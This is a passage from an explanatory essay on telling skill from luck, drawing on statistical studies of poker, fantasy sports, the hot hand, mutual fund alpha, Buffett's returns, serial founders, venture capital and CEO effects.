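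One study used a year of online poker data, covering 76.9 million hands and over 600,000 players. It ranked everyone who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months by their results, then compared random samples of hands that the top and bottom 1% played in the next six months. The top group did better than the bottom group in 53% of comparisons over 10 hands, 57% over 100, 71% over 1,000 and 96% over 10,000. The share passed 75% at about 1,500 hands.

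This is good evidence that poker involves lasting skill, because the ranking and the test used different hands. But the figure of 1,500 hands is for the best 1% of players against the worst 1%. When Potter van Loon and colleagues compared the best 10% with the worst 10%, it took about 6,500 hands, and two typical players would need even more. Half the players in the data played 71 hands or fewer.

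Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler reached the opposite conclusion in *Measuring skill and chance in games* (2020). They calculated Elo ratings for the players of several games and used the spread to measure the skill in each game. Their benchmark was a set of real chess results with half replaced by coin tosses. Poker involved less skill than this "50% chess", and about as much as chess with three-quarters of the results replaced. The two findings are compatible, since a contest can be mostly luck over one sitting but mostly skill over several months. A court that wants a single answer therefore has to choose the number of hands over which to judge poker.

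Getty, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Luck and the Law*, studied fantasy sports, in which people pick imaginary teams of real athletes and score points based on how the athletes perform. FanDuel, a fantasy sports company with an obvious interest in the result, supplied the data and paid for part of the work but, according to the paper, had no editorial control.

Their method compares each player's share of wins in the first half of a season with their share in the second. On a graph of one against the other, skill spreads the players out along the diagonal, because good players do well in both halves, while luck scatters them in every direction. Getty and colleagues divided the variance across the diagonal by the variance along it and subtracted the result from 1. If skill has variance $S$ and luck has variance $L$ in each half, and all players count equally, this gives

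$$1 - \frac{L}{2S + L} = \frac{S}{S + L/2}$$

which is simply the reliability of the full season. The figure passed one half for people who had entered at least about 5 basketball contests, 20 baseball contests, 25 American football contests or 40 hockey contests.

Getty and colleagues also compared real entries with random line-ups that obeyed the rules. The real entries' win rate ranged from 62% in hockey to 95% in basketball. This shows that the choice of athletes matters, but not that some customers choose better than others, since everyone might be equally good at beating a random line-up. The comparison of half-seasons is better evidence that customers differ in skill.

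Professional American football came out very close to pure skill despite its short season, which puzzled Getty and colleagues. Their formula may be partly responsible, because it gives a team with 15 wins and 1 loss over four times the weight of a team with 8 wins and 8 losses, and such lopsided records are more common in short seasons. Fantasy baseball ranked as more skilful than baseball itself. In theScore's *Skill matters in fantasy sports, but here's how much luck you need*, Getty's co-author Anette Hosoi suggests that statistics have opened a wider gap between the best and worst fantasy managers than exists between real baseball teams.

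Fantasy managers profit from finding athletes the company has underpriced. Getty and colleagues note that if the company priced every athlete exactly by expected points, all sensible line-ups would be equally good and luck alone would decide the contest.

### Why better players leave more to luck

No hitter in baseball's American or National League has batted .400 over a full season since Ted Williams hit .406 in 1941. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that this shows hitters have improved, though fans often take it as a sign of decline. The league average has stayed near .260 for most of the sport's history, but the best and worst hitters have both moved closer to it. Gould reasoned that human ability has a limit, so as training and recruitment improve, the average player approaches that limit and the best have less room to stand out. The league average hasn't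 risen because pitchers and fielders have improved too.

A fairly small decrease in the spread of batting averages can make .400 hitters extremely rare. If averages follow a bell curve around .260 with a standard deviation of .040, about one hitter in 4,300 reaches .400. With a standard deviation of .030, only about one in 650,000 does. Luck also matters more when the spread is narrower, as in the golf league after it expelled all but its best players. Over 500 at-bats, chance gives a hitter's average a standard deviation of about .020, so it accounts for 24% of the variance when the overall standard deviation is .040 and 43% when it is .030.

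As competitors improve, luck often matters more in deciding who wins, which Mauboussin calls the *paradox of skill*. This happens only when the improvement makes them more equal. If a few players adopt a much better technique that the others can't copy, average skill rises and luck matters less. Mauboussin gives the Olympic men's marathon as an example of rising standards and shrinking differences. In 1932 the winner finished nearly 40 minutes ahead of the runner in 20th place, but by 2012 the gap was less than ten minutes.

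A larger field can have a similar effect at the top, even if the average competitor is no better. The economist Robert Frank simulated contests for *Success and Luck* (2016), giving each of 100,000 contestants random scores between 0 and 100 for ability, effort and luck. Luck counted for only 2% of the final score, and ability and effort counted equally for the rest. The winners still had an average luck score of about 90, and 78% of them did not have the highest combined ability and effort in their contest.

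In Frank's simulation, luck accounts for less than 0.1% of the variance across the whole field, so the reliability is over 0.999. Luck still decides most of the contests because a field of 100,000 contains many people with nearly perfect ability and effort, and the winner must also be lucky to beat them. But as in Klement's simulation of investors, the winners are nearly as good as the best contestants. Under Frank's rules, they average about 99.6 out of 100 for ability and effort, while the best contestant in each field averages about 99.8.

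### Skilled compared with whom?

A champion can therefore be extremely skilled and still have won the championship by luck, because someone far more skilled than most people may be only slightly more skilled than the other finalists. Suppose, using invented figures, that the eight finalists in an Olympic 100-metre race differ in skill with a standard deviation of 0.04 seconds, and that each runner's time varies from race to race with a standard deviation of 0.06 seconds. Luck then accounts for 69% of the variance in their times, and another race could easily produce a different medallist. An untrained adult would still finish several seconds behind all eight every time.

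Simkin and Roychowdhury compared 371 chess grandmasters and international masters born between 1901 and 1943. Bobby Fischer had the highest rating, 2780. Elo's model predicts that he would score 85% on average against a random member of this group, but only about 64% against someone rated 100 points below him. Against a club player rated 1500, he would lose about three games in a million. One game against the club player is enough to show that Fischer is stronger, but it would take dozens against a close rival.

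People who argue about whether success reflects skill or luck are often making different comparisons. A coach may be comparing an athlete with everyone who never made the team, while a sceptic is comparing the athlete with the runner-up. Even an official title may reflect a narrow comparison. A junior champion, for instance, has beaten only other juniors, some almost a year younger.

### The hot hand

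So far we have assumed that each competitor's skill stays fixed for the season. But basketball fans often believe that a player who has just made several shots has a "hot hand" and is more likely to make the next one. If they are right, a streak can show a temporary rise in ability.

Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky tested this belief in *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985). They examined the Philadelphia 76ers' shots from the 1980–81 season, then free throws, and then ran a controlled experiment with college players that removed the influence of defenders and shot selection. In all three, players were about as likely to score after hits as after misses. They concluded that fans were seeing patterns in random sequences, and for about thirty years the hot hand was a standard example of a cognitive illusion.

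In 2018 Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo showed that the test had a subtle bias. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin three times, looks only at the tosses that come right after a head, and records what share of them are heads. Two of the eight equally likely sequences have no head in the first two tosses, so they give no result. The other six are as follows.

| Sequence | Tosses that follow a head | Share of those that are heads |
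|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 100% |
| HHT | 2 | 50% |
| HTH | 1 | 0% |
| HTT | 1 | 0% |
| THH | 1 | 100% |
| THT | 1 | 0% |

The average share is only 42%, though the coin is fair. Four of the eight tosses that follow a head are also heads, but they bunch together in a few sequences, such as HHH, and each sequence counts only once in the average.

The same happens when researchers calculate a percentage for each basketball player and then average them. A player who takes 100 shots, each with a 50% chance of going in, should make about 46% of the shots that follow three hits in a row and about 54% of those that follow three misses. Equal percentages are therefore evidence for a hot hand. In the 1985 experiment, players shot about 3 percentage points better after three hits than after three misses. Miller and Sanjurjo's correction raised this to about 13 points, which is a large effect for a basketball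 player.

Miller and Sanjurjo (2024) acknowledge in *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy* that the reversal rested largely on one statistic, and on a data set too small to test individual players. They therefore analysed four controlled shooting data sets with several methods and again found strong evidence of a hot hand.

The hot hand seems to be smaller and less general in real competition. Pelechrinis and Winston (2022) found it in only a small subset of NBA players. Lantis and Nesson (2024) found it in the NBA's three-point contest, but only for consecutive shots from the same spot. In online chess, *Investigating Experiential Effects in Online Chess using a Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis* (2025) found little evidence that winning or losing one game affects the next, though a few players may be exceptions, and Poignant (2026) found no hot hand.

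People can also exaggerate an effect that exists. Kukavica and Narayanan looked for a hot hand in the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, using data on 230,000 questions from 3,900 episodes, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Contestants performed slightly better for a short time after a run of correct answers. But they sometimes choose how much to bet on their next answer, and their bets implied that they overestimated the effect by up to ten times.

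The original claim that the hot hand is an illusion now looks wrong, at least for repeated shots under controlled conditions. But fans and players probably read too much into most streaks, because the effect is modest and fades quickly.

A hot hand counts as skill when predicting a player's next shot, because it is likely to last until then, but as luck when predicting next season. The possibility of a hot hand also makes a streak weaker evidence of lasting ability. Suppose one shooter normally makes 60% of his shots and another makes 50%. If those chances never change, ten consecutive hits are 6.2 times as likely from the better shooter. If each has a hot day one day in ten, on which he makes 20 percentage points more of his shots, the ratio for ten hits in a row on the same day falls to 4.4. For ten hits from single shots on ten different days, the ratio would be 5.8, because one hot day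 couldn't explain them all.

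## Do investors who beat the market have skill?

Bill Miller's fund, Legg Mason Value Trust, beat the S&P 500 index of large American companies in each of the 15 years from 1991 to 2005. *What's Luck Got to Do with It?* (Zweig, 2007) reports that $10,000 put into the fund in 1990 would have grown to $92,033 by July 2007.

Published estimates of the probability of Bill Miller's 15-year streak range from one in 2.3 million to three in four. Wikipedia's *Bill Miller (investor)* attributes the lowest estimate to Michael Mauboussin. MacroBusiness' *Statistics lessons from The Drunkard's Walk* (2011) gives another widely quoted figure, one in 372,529. Both figures are for a single manager named in advance. A coin-tosser would have one chance in 32,768 of winning 15 times in a row, but fewer than half of all funds beat the index in a typical year. The chance is about one in 372,529 if 42.5% of funds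 beat the index each year, and one in 2.3 million if just under 38% do.

The physicist Leonard Mlodinow objected that nobody had named Miller in advance. He put the chance that a thousand coin-tossers starting in 1991 would produce at least one perfect record at about 3%, and the chance that some manager would have such a run at some point in four decades at about 75%. The second figure depends heavily on the assumption that each manager has an even chance of beating the index each year. At those odds, it takes about 3,400 managers, all working for 40 years, to reach 75%. If each beats the index in only 42.5% of years, the chance that the same group produces such a run is 13%.

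The probability that Miller was merely lucky also depends on how often skilled managers have such runs, so none of these figures gives it. If one investor in 100 is skilled and wins 60% of the time, as assumed earlier, 15 straight wins raise the probability of skill from 1% to 13%.

Miller called the streak "an accident of the calendar" and said it would not exist if the year ended in a different month, according to The Big Picture's *The Wyatt Earp Effect* (2013). A count of winning years also ignores how much a manager won or lost by, so researchers prefer to measure the size of a manager's advantage after adjusting for risk. In the five years after the streak, Miller's fund lost 9% a year and came last of the 840 funds in its category, according to FT Alphaville's *Randomness & The Lesson Of Bill Miller* (2011).

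### What alpha measures

A fund can beat the index without any skill. Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Luck versus Skill*, point out that a manager can raise returns by borrowing money to invest or by buying shares with a high *beta*, which tend to rise and fall by more than the market. Investors could do the same with an index fund and a loan. If the market returns 8% more than safe government bills, a fund with a beta of 1.5 should return 12% more than bills. If it returns 13% more, the extra 1% is its *alpha*.

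Most studies also adjust for other simple strategies that have paid well in the past. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, use the following equation for a fund's return $R$ in each month:

$$R - R_f = \alpha + b\,(R_M - R_f) + s\,\text{SMB} + h\,\text{HML} + m\,\text{MOM} + e$$

Here $R_f$ is the return on government bills and $R_M$ the return on the market. SMB is the difference in return between small and big companies, HML that between cheap "value" shares and expensive "growth" shares, and MOM that between shares that have recently done well and those that have done badly. The coefficients $b$, $s$, $h$ and $m$ measure how strongly the fund's return moves with each of these *factors*. Alpha is the average return left over, and $e$ is the month's remaining noise. The version without MOM is the three-factor model, and the full version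 is the four-factor model.

The adjustment can be large. MOM averaged 0.79% a month between 1984 and 2006, so a fund with a coefficient of only 0.2 on MOM would have gained about 1.9% a year by following a mechanical rule.

A fund's estimated alpha still reflects both skill and luck. The part that corresponds to skill is its *true alpha*, the average alpha it would approach over a very long time.

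Investors can't all have positive true alphas, because together they own the market, and before costs one investor's gain over the market is another's loss. Fama and French found that American mutual funds, weighted by size, beat comparable passive portfolios by 0.13% a year before fund expenses and trailed them by 0.81% after. Fund investors as a group therefore got almost nothing in return for what they paid for active management. But the average before expenses could be near zero even if some managers were very good and others very bad.

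### A simulated world without skill

To test whether some managers have skill, researchers estimate how widely alphas would vary if all managers were equally good. In his notes on the study, Cochrane explains that some skill must exist if the actual spread is wider than luck can explain. This is the same idea as subtracting coin-toss variance from a league table. But funds differ in how long they last and how much risk they take, and their returns don't follow a bell curve, so no simple formula gives the spread that luck alone would produce.

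The *bootstrap* avoids this problem by reusing the funds' own returns. Fama and French first estimated each fund's alpha and subtracted it from the fund's monthly returns. The adjusted funds were as volatile as the real ones but had true alphas of exactly zero. They then drew 273 months at random from the 273 months between January 1984 and September 2006, allowing repeats, and estimated every fund's alpha again from those months. Any alpha in these new estimates was due to luck. They repeated the draw 10,000 times.

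They compared funds by *t-statistic*, which is a fund's estimated alpha divided by the typical size of the error in that estimate, so that a short or erratic record counts for less. The table gives some of their results for 3,156 funds under the three-factor model.

| Position among all funds | All true alphas zero (simulated) | Actual funds, after expenses | Actual funds, before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
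| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 50th percentile | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

Before expenses, the best funds did better than expected from luck alone and the worst did worse, which suggests that managers differ in skill. After expenses, only the top few per cent did as well as they would have if every manager had just enough skill to cover costs. Funds around the 90th percentile beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year over their time in the sample, but Fama and French concluded that without luck most of them would probably have trailed their benchmarks after expenses.

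They also repeated the simulation with skill added, to see how much was needed to match the real results. Before expenses, the best fit came from true alphas with a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. The average standard error of a fund's estimated alpha was 3.4% a year. Dividing the square of the first figure by the sum of both squares gives a reliability of about 0.12, even though the average fund's record was more than nine years long.

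According to Kelley's formula, a typical fund that beat its benchmark by 5% a year before expenses probably has a true alpha of about 0.6%, which is less than the average fund's expenses of about 1.3%. The fund would need to have beaten its benchmark by about 11% a year before we should expect its true alpha to cover those expenses. Yet a standard deviation of 1.25% in true alpha also implies that about 70 of the 3,156 funds had true alphas above 2.5% a year before expenses, though their records looked much like those of lucky funds.

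### Why an earlier study found more skill

Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Can Mutual Fund “Stars” Really Pick Stocks?* (2005), which used a bootstrap on funds from 1975 to 2002. Of 1,788 funds that lasted at least five years, they estimated that nine would achieve alphas above 10% a year after costs by luck alone, but 29 funds did so. They estimated that about half the managers with alphas above 7% had talent and the rest were lucky. Most of the evidence of skill came from funds that bought growth shares, and it was stronger in the first half of the period.

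The studies' results differ partly because they cover different years and different funds. Kosowski and colleagues required five years of returns, which left out many funds that failed quickly. Fama and French required only eight months of returns after a fund reached $5 million in assets.

The two studies also shuffled the months differently. Kosowski and colleagues drew returns separately for each fund, while Fama and French used the same months for all of them. Funds often own the same shares, so if technology companies do unexpectedly well, dozens of funds get lucky together. Shuffling each fund separately breaks those links. The simulations then hardly ever produce a large group of lucky funds, so a real group of lucky funds looks like a group of skilled managers. Kosowski and colleagues reported that the real 95th-percentile fund beat its simulated counterpart in over 99% of runs. When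 Fama and French used shared months on the same period, the figure was 82% with the earlier study's rules for including funds, and 68% with their own. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2016), in *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance*, compared the two methods on British funds and also found that the earlier one gave narrow margins of error.

Fama and French's method has the opposite fault and often misses real skill. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tried both methods on artificial data in which they knew which funds were skilled. In five-year samples with no skilled funds, the separate-shuffling test should have falsely detected skill 5% of the time, but it did so between 8.5% and 23% of the time, depending on the percentile examined. When they made 5% of the funds skilled, with alphas averaging about 4.5% a year, Fama and French's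 test detected skill at most 15% of the time, even with a lenient standard of proof.

The problem comes from funds with short histories. A fund with 23 months of returns may appear in only 11 of the months drawn, and estimates from so few months are sometimes far too high. The simulation of pure luck then produces too many extreme results, so skill doesn't stand out. After correcting for this, Harvey and Liu found that the evidence for skill falls between the findings of the two studies.

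### How many managers are skilled?

The bootstrap tests whether any skill exists, but Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, tried to count the funds that have it. They used each fund's *p-value*, the probability that a fund with a true alpha of zero would get an estimate at least as far from zero by luck. P-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for funds whose true alpha is zero, and should be close to 0 for funds with large alphas, positive or negative. If 37.5% of funds have p-values above 0.5, then about 75% of all funds have zero alpha, because the other half of the zero-alpha funds must have p-values below 0.5.

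This also gives the number of funds that look significantly good only by luck. If 75% of funds have zero alpha and 5% of those look significantly good by chance, 3.75% of all funds are lucky. If 5.6% of all funds look significantly good, only about 1.9% of all funds are skilled.

The method classed 75.4% of 2,076 American funds from 1975 to 2006 as having zero alpha after costs, 24.0% as having negative alpha and 0.6% as having positive alpha. The 0.6% was too small to distinguish from zero. The share with positive alpha had been 14.4% in early 1990, so successful managers had become much rarer as the industry grew. Before expenses, 9.6% of funds had positive alphas.

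These results don't show that hardly any managers have skill, though people often cite them as evidence of that. Barras and colleagues called a fund skilled only if it did more than cover its costs. A manager who chooses shares well enough to earn back a 1% fee is more skilled than one who doesn't, but neither counts as skilled under that definition.

The method also misses many funds whose alphas differ from zero. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, simulated funds with true alphas of plus or minus 2% a year and found that the method classed 65% of them as zero-alpha. Returns are so noisy that a fund with a real advantage can easily have a p-value above 0.5. They also pointed out that the original results contradict each other. If 75% of funds have zero alpha after expenses of about 1% a year, at least 75% should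 have positive alpha before expenses, but the method found only about 10%.

In a reply with the same title, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2019) showed that with data up to 2018 the error rate falls from 65% to 32%, which still means missing about a third of the funds with a 2% advantage. Hsu, Kyriakou and colleagues, in *Informative Covariates, False Discoveries and Mutual Fund Performance*, increased the method's power by up to 30% in simulations by adding other information about each fund. The original 0.6% is therefore best read as the share of funds that the data and method of 2010 could identify as skilled, and the true share is probably higher.

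### Why winners don't keep winning

A common argument against skill is that last year's best funds seldom stay on top. S&P Dow Jones Indices checks this in regular scorecards, for example by counting how many funds in the top quarter stay there in later years. In a draft of their study, Fama and French (2009) found that persistence was temporary and had largely disappeared after 1992, but Kosowski and colleagues found that the top tenth of managers continued to do well.

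These tests can easily miss skill, because a year's ranking depends so much on luck. Swedroe's *Sorting Luck From Skill* describes a study by Cornell of 1,034 funds that invest in large value companies, in which about 92% of the variation in annual performance was noise. That implies a reliability of 0.08. Under the normal model, a fund in the top quarter one year would then have a 28% chance of being there the next year, compared with 25% if skill didn't exist. Its chance of staying there for four more years would be about 1.1%, compared with 0.4%. Of 250 funds that start in the top quarter, we should therefore expect about three to stay there throughout if skill exists and one if it doesn't, so we can't tell from a scorecard with almost no survivors whether skill exists.

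In 2004, the economists Jonathan Berk and Richard Green argued that fund managers would not keep beating the market even if they had a lot of skill and investors could recognise it. Good ideas are limited, so a manager with more money to invest has to either buy more of the same shares, which pushes up their prices, or buy less promising ones. If investors keep sending money to a manager who seems likely to beat the market, the fund grows until the manager's advantage only just covers the fund's costs.

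Suppose that one manager can beat the market by 5% on the first dollar and another by 3%, and that each extra billion dollars reduces the advantage by one percentage point. Both charge a 1% fee. Investors will give the first manager $4 billion and the second $2 billion, at which point each beats the market by 1% before fees and only matches it after fees. Their percentage returns are now the same, but the more skilled manager has a larger fund and so earns $40 million a year more than the market would have before fees, compared with $20 million for the other.

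In this model, high returns don't persist because investors compete with each other, so the lack of persistence isn't evidence for or against managers' skill. The model also makes it harder to define skill as whatever would recur if someone repeated the same task, because a manager who became famous running $100 million faces a harder task when running $4 billion.

Some of the evidence fits. Barras and colleagues found that 18% of the funds with the largest inflows were skilled over the five years ending with the inflow, but only 2.4% were over the next five. The best results in Fama and French's study also came disproportionately from small funds.

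But Fama and French reject most of the predictions of Berk and Green's model. If money moved as the model describes, funds would on average break even after costs, and bad managers would lose their investors. In fact, most funds fall short, and the worst large funds do at least as badly as the worst small ones. Fama and French also object that the model gives investors as a whole positive alphas before costs, which is impossible. This objection would not hold if mutual funds gained at other investors' expense, but they find little evidence of such gains. Berk and Green are probably right that money flows to successful funds and erodes their advantage, but many investors stay with poor managers for years.

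### Measuring skill in dollars

If competition removes differences in returns, we need another measure of skill. *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2015) multiplies each fund's return above its benchmark, before fees, by the amount of money the fund manages. This "value added" is the money a fund takes from the market. The average fund added about $3.2 million a year, and large differences between funds lasted for up to ten years.

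That persistence is the best evidence for Berk and Green's argument, because it appears in the measure where their theory predicts it. The average is less impressive than it sounds, because a few very successful funds account for much of it and more than half the funds had negative estimates.

The measure also gives great weight to size, which can reflect advertising or a famous name. A $10 billion fund that beats its benchmark by 0.1% adds $10 million a year, while a $100 million fund would have to beat its benchmark by 10% to add as much. Fund size changes slowly, so a large fund with a small lasting advantage will keep appearing near the top. Size also multiplies the effect of luck. If a $10 billion fund beats its benchmark by 5% in one lucky year, that year adds $500 million to its record.

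Value added also depends on the benchmark. Berk and van Binsbergen compared funds with Vanguard index funds that investors could actually have bought, which is a sensible way to measure what a manager offered beyond the alternatives. But those index funds have costs, so a manager gets some credit for providing a diversified portfolio as well as for choosing shares. The fund's investors may receive none of the value added, since the managers can take it all in fees.

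### Does a formula explain away Buffett's record?

Warren Buffett has a much longer record than most fund managers. In *Buffett's Alpha* (2018), Andrea Frazzini, David Kabiller and Lasse Pedersen analysed the shares of his company, Berkshire Hathaway, from October 1976 to March 2017. The shares returned an average of 18.6% a year more than government bills, while the American stock market returned 7.5% more.

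Berkshire's shares were also more volatile than the market. Dividing the extra return by the volatility gives the *Sharpe ratio*, which was 0.79 for Berkshire and 0.49 for the market. Berkshire's ratio is excellent for a 40-year period, but its advantage over the market is smaller than the raw returns suggest. The difference comes largely from borrowing. Frazzini and colleagues estimated that Buffett invested about $1.70 for every dollar of shareholders' money, and that much of the borrowed money came from insurance premiums, which Berkshire could hold cheaply until it had to pay claims.

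Berkshire still had a large alpha after adjusting for the usual factors. Frazzini and colleagues then added two more. One compares the returns of low-beta and high-beta shares, adjusted for their different levels of risk. The other compares the returns of profitable, growing and safe companies with those of their opposites. With these included, Berkshire's alpha was no longer statistically significant. The researchers concluded that Buffett's success was "neither luck nor magic" but a reward for buying cheap, safe, high-quality shares with borrowed money.

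Berkshire's remaining alpha wasn't statistically significant, but the estimate was still large, at several per cent a year, and even 40 years of such volatile returns aren't enough to tell whether it was real. Frazzini and colleagues worked with AQR, an investment firm that had a commercial interest in the finding because it sells strategies based on factors like these.

Even if the factors explain Buffett's whole record, whether he counts as skilled depends on what we compare him with. An investor today who can buy a cheap fund that follows the same factors should pay a manager only for what the manager adds to them. But in 1976 no such fund existed, and researchers did not describe the two extra factors until decades later. Buffett had found a better method than other investors of the time, and the factors describe that method.

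Following Berkshire's strategy was also harder than the formula suggests. Between July 1998 and February 2000, Berkshire's shares lost 44% while the market gained 32%. Many managers would have changed their strategy or lost their clients. The ability to keep to a sound method through such a period is a lasting trait that improves results, so it counts as skill.

The analysis does weaken Buffett's record as evidence of skill in another way. If one style explains nearly all of the record, it may reflect a single good decision, like ten winning years from holding one company's shares. An investor who adopted the same style for bad reasons, borrowed as heavily and stuck with it would have done about as well. Other investors committed just as firmly to styles that failed, and researchers looking for factors pick out the styles that made money.

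His explanations are therefore important evidence. He set out his method in a 1984 talk, long before anyone had built these factors, and most of the returns in the study came after it. Someone who had found a profitable style by chance would have been less likely to give a good reason for it in advance.

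## Do successful founders and executives have skill?

Researchers can compare each of a fund manager's monthly returns with an index, but most founders start only one or two companies, and many chief executives run only one. Even a long business career may contain few independent trials, since ten good years can come from a single product. A company's results also depend on its staff, its rivals, the state of its market and the condition in which the previous chief executive left it.

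People also tend to overlook failed businesses. Suppose that 1,000 firms bet everything on one new product while 1,000 others are more cautious. Of the bold firms, 100 become very profitable and 900 close. Of the cautious firms, 150 become very profitable and 850 survive with ordinary profits. Boldness is the worse policy, since it leads to high profits 10% of the time instead of 15%. But a researcher who studies only firms that still exist will find that every bold one is very profitable, compared with 15% of the cautious ones. Writers who look for the shared habits of great companies can easily make this mistake, and so can anyone who judges what makes a good founder from the founders they have heard of.

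### Founders who try again

In *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010) partly avoided this problem by using a database of companies that had received venture capital, including those that later failed. Venture capital is money that specialist firms invest in young companies in return for shares. The database covered 8,753 founders, mostly from 1986 to 2000. Gompers and colleagues counted a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007.

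After adjustment for industry, year, location and similar factors, founders who had already succeeded once had an estimated 30% chance of succeeding with their next company. Experience alone made little difference, since the estimate was 22% for founders who had failed before and 21% for first-time founders. (*Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*, a summary by Lerner (2010), gives the last two figures as 20% and 18%.)

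Founders who had succeeded before were about 8.5 percentage points more likely to succeed in their next venture than founders who had failed. When each result is either a success or a failure, this gap roughly equals the correlation between the results of one venture and the next. If that correlation comes entirely from lasting skill, the reliability of a single venture's result is about 0.085, similar to that of one year's return for the mutual funds in the previous section. A record of about eleven ventures would have a reliability of one half.

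The true gap may be larger, because the study includes only founders whom investors funded. The published counts imply that about 12% of founders who succeeded with their first company appear again with a second, compared with 7% of those who failed. Investors probably funded the most promising of the failed founders again, so the 22% figure is likely too high for failed founders in general.

### Is good timing a skill?

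Fifty-two percent of the computer companies founded in 1983 eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Gompers and colleagues therefore divided each founder's first result into "market timing" (the success rate of other start-ups in the same industry and year) and "managerial skill" (how much better or worse the founder did than that rate predicted).

Managerial skill and starting the first company in a favourable industry and year both predicted later success. Founders at the 75th percentile for industry and year had a 30.5% chance of success with their next company, compared with 23.7% for those at the 25th percentile. The gap for managerial skill was almost the same.

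The case for timing as a skill is weak. Gompers and colleagues argue that it is one because founders who timed their first company well tended to time the next one well too, but founders who stayed in an industry that happened to take off would produce the same pattern. About 61% of second companies were in the same industry as the first, and nearly half of all later ventures were in computing and the internet, which boomed in the 1990s. When the researchers adjusted for both industry and year, the estimated effect fell from 0.17 to 0.02 and was no longer statistically significant. They attribute the drop to good timing being concentrated in a few periods, mainly in the internet and biotechnology industries.

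Founders with good timing in their first company also did better than their industry peers in their second, but founders who had beaten their peers the first time did not show better timing later. Gompers and colleagues suggest that a well-timed success helps a founder attract good engineers, customers and suppliers for the next company, whether or not the founder is a better manager. If so, some of previously successful founders' advantage comes from their reputation.

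The effect of experienced investors fits this explanation. First-time founders had a 21% chance of success when backed by an experienced venture capital firm and a 14% chance when backed by a less experienced one. For founders who had already succeeded, the chance was about 32% either way. Their reputation may already have brought them the help that a well-connected investor provides, or they may have been better founders who needed less help.

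### Venture capital firms

Success lasts longer among firms that invest in start-ups than among mutual funds. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2020) cites a 2005 finding by Kaplan and Schoar that the returns of one private equity fund and the same firm's next fund had a correlation of nearly 0.5. Private equity funds invest in companies that are not on the stock market, including start-ups. One fund's return would be a fairly good measure of a firm's skill if skill were the only cause of this correlation, but a firm's successive funds often overlap in time and invest in the same industries, so they can share the same luck.

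Nanda and colleagues therefore studied individual investments, which let them account for how well each industry and region was doing at the time. Their data covered 46,013 investments between 1961 and 2008, according to IESE Insight. They found that each additional IPO among a firm's first ten investments predicted an IPO rate up to 8% higher among its later investments, though the effect faded over time.

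Nanda and colleagues found that the early successes came largely from investing in the right places at the right times, and that the successful firms were no better than others at choosing places and times afterwards. But these firms went on to invest in later funding rounds and alongside larger groups of investors. The researchers concluded that early success gave firms access to better deals, which kept them ahead.

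Institutional Investor's *Luck and Reputation Matter in Venture Capital. Skill Doesn’t* overstates the conclusion, because firms could still differ in how well they judge or advise founders. But the fading of the effect fits a temporary advantage better than lasting skill. Someone choosing a venture capital firm could reasonably prefer one with early successes, because its access to good deals may continue for some years even if that access came from luck.

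### How long must a company excel?

Wiggins and Ruefli (2002), in *Sustained competitive advantage*, followed 6,772 firms over 25 years and found that only a very small minority performed exceptionally well, and very rarely for long. Among thousands of companies, a few may stay highly profitable for many years by chance, so even a rare record like this does not rule out luck.

*Lucky or Good?* (2010) describes an early version of a study by Andrew Henderson, Michael Raynor and Mumtaz Ahmed. Of 865 companies with at least 11 years of data, 45 had ranked in the top tenth for performance five or more times. If every company had an independent 10% chance of reaching the top tenth each year, we would expect about two of the 865 to get there at least five times in 11 years, and about 37 to do so in 20 years. We therefore need to know how long the companies' records are to judge whether 45 is more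 than chance would produce.

Company results are also not independent from year to year, because a factory or a popular product can keep profits high for several years even if nobody does anything clever. *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?* (Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed, 2012) compared American company data from 1965 to 2008 with a chance process called a *Markov chain*. In this process, a company's rank next year depends on its rank this year and on luck, and the same probabilities apply to every company.

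For example, suppose that 1,000 companies each have a 10% chance of starting in the top tenth. If ranks were independent from year to year, we would expect only 0.01 companies to spend five straight years there, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for a company that did. But if a company in the top tenth has a 50% chance of staying there each year, we would expect about six companies to spend five straight years there by chance. The run would have to last twelve years before we would expect fewer than 0.05 companies to achieve it by chance.

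Rural Lifestyle Dealer's *Three Rules for Making a Company Truly Great*, an article from the same research programme, reports that several hundred companies out of thousands did well enough for long enough to count as truly exceptional. That suggests chance does not explain every long run of success. But this finding can't show that managers were responsible. A patent or a site with cheap raw materials could also keep a company ahead for decades, and its managers might do no better than others at a different company.

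### How much do chief executives matter?

Studies of the "CEO effect" try to separate the influence of chief executives from that of their companies. They usually measure performance by return on assets, a year's profit divided by the value of the company's assets. Researchers first calculate how much of the variance in this figure is explained by differences between years, then industries, then firms. The CEO effect is the additional variance explained by differences between the chief executives of each firm. It is large if companies do consistently better under some chief executives than under others.

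Fitza (2014) argued in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* that most of this effect could be chance. He found a CEO effect of 17.7% in real American data. When he replaced every company's profits with random numbers, which no chief executive could influence, he still found an average effect of 13.3%. Subtracting the top of the range that random numbers produced left a CEO effect of 3.9%.

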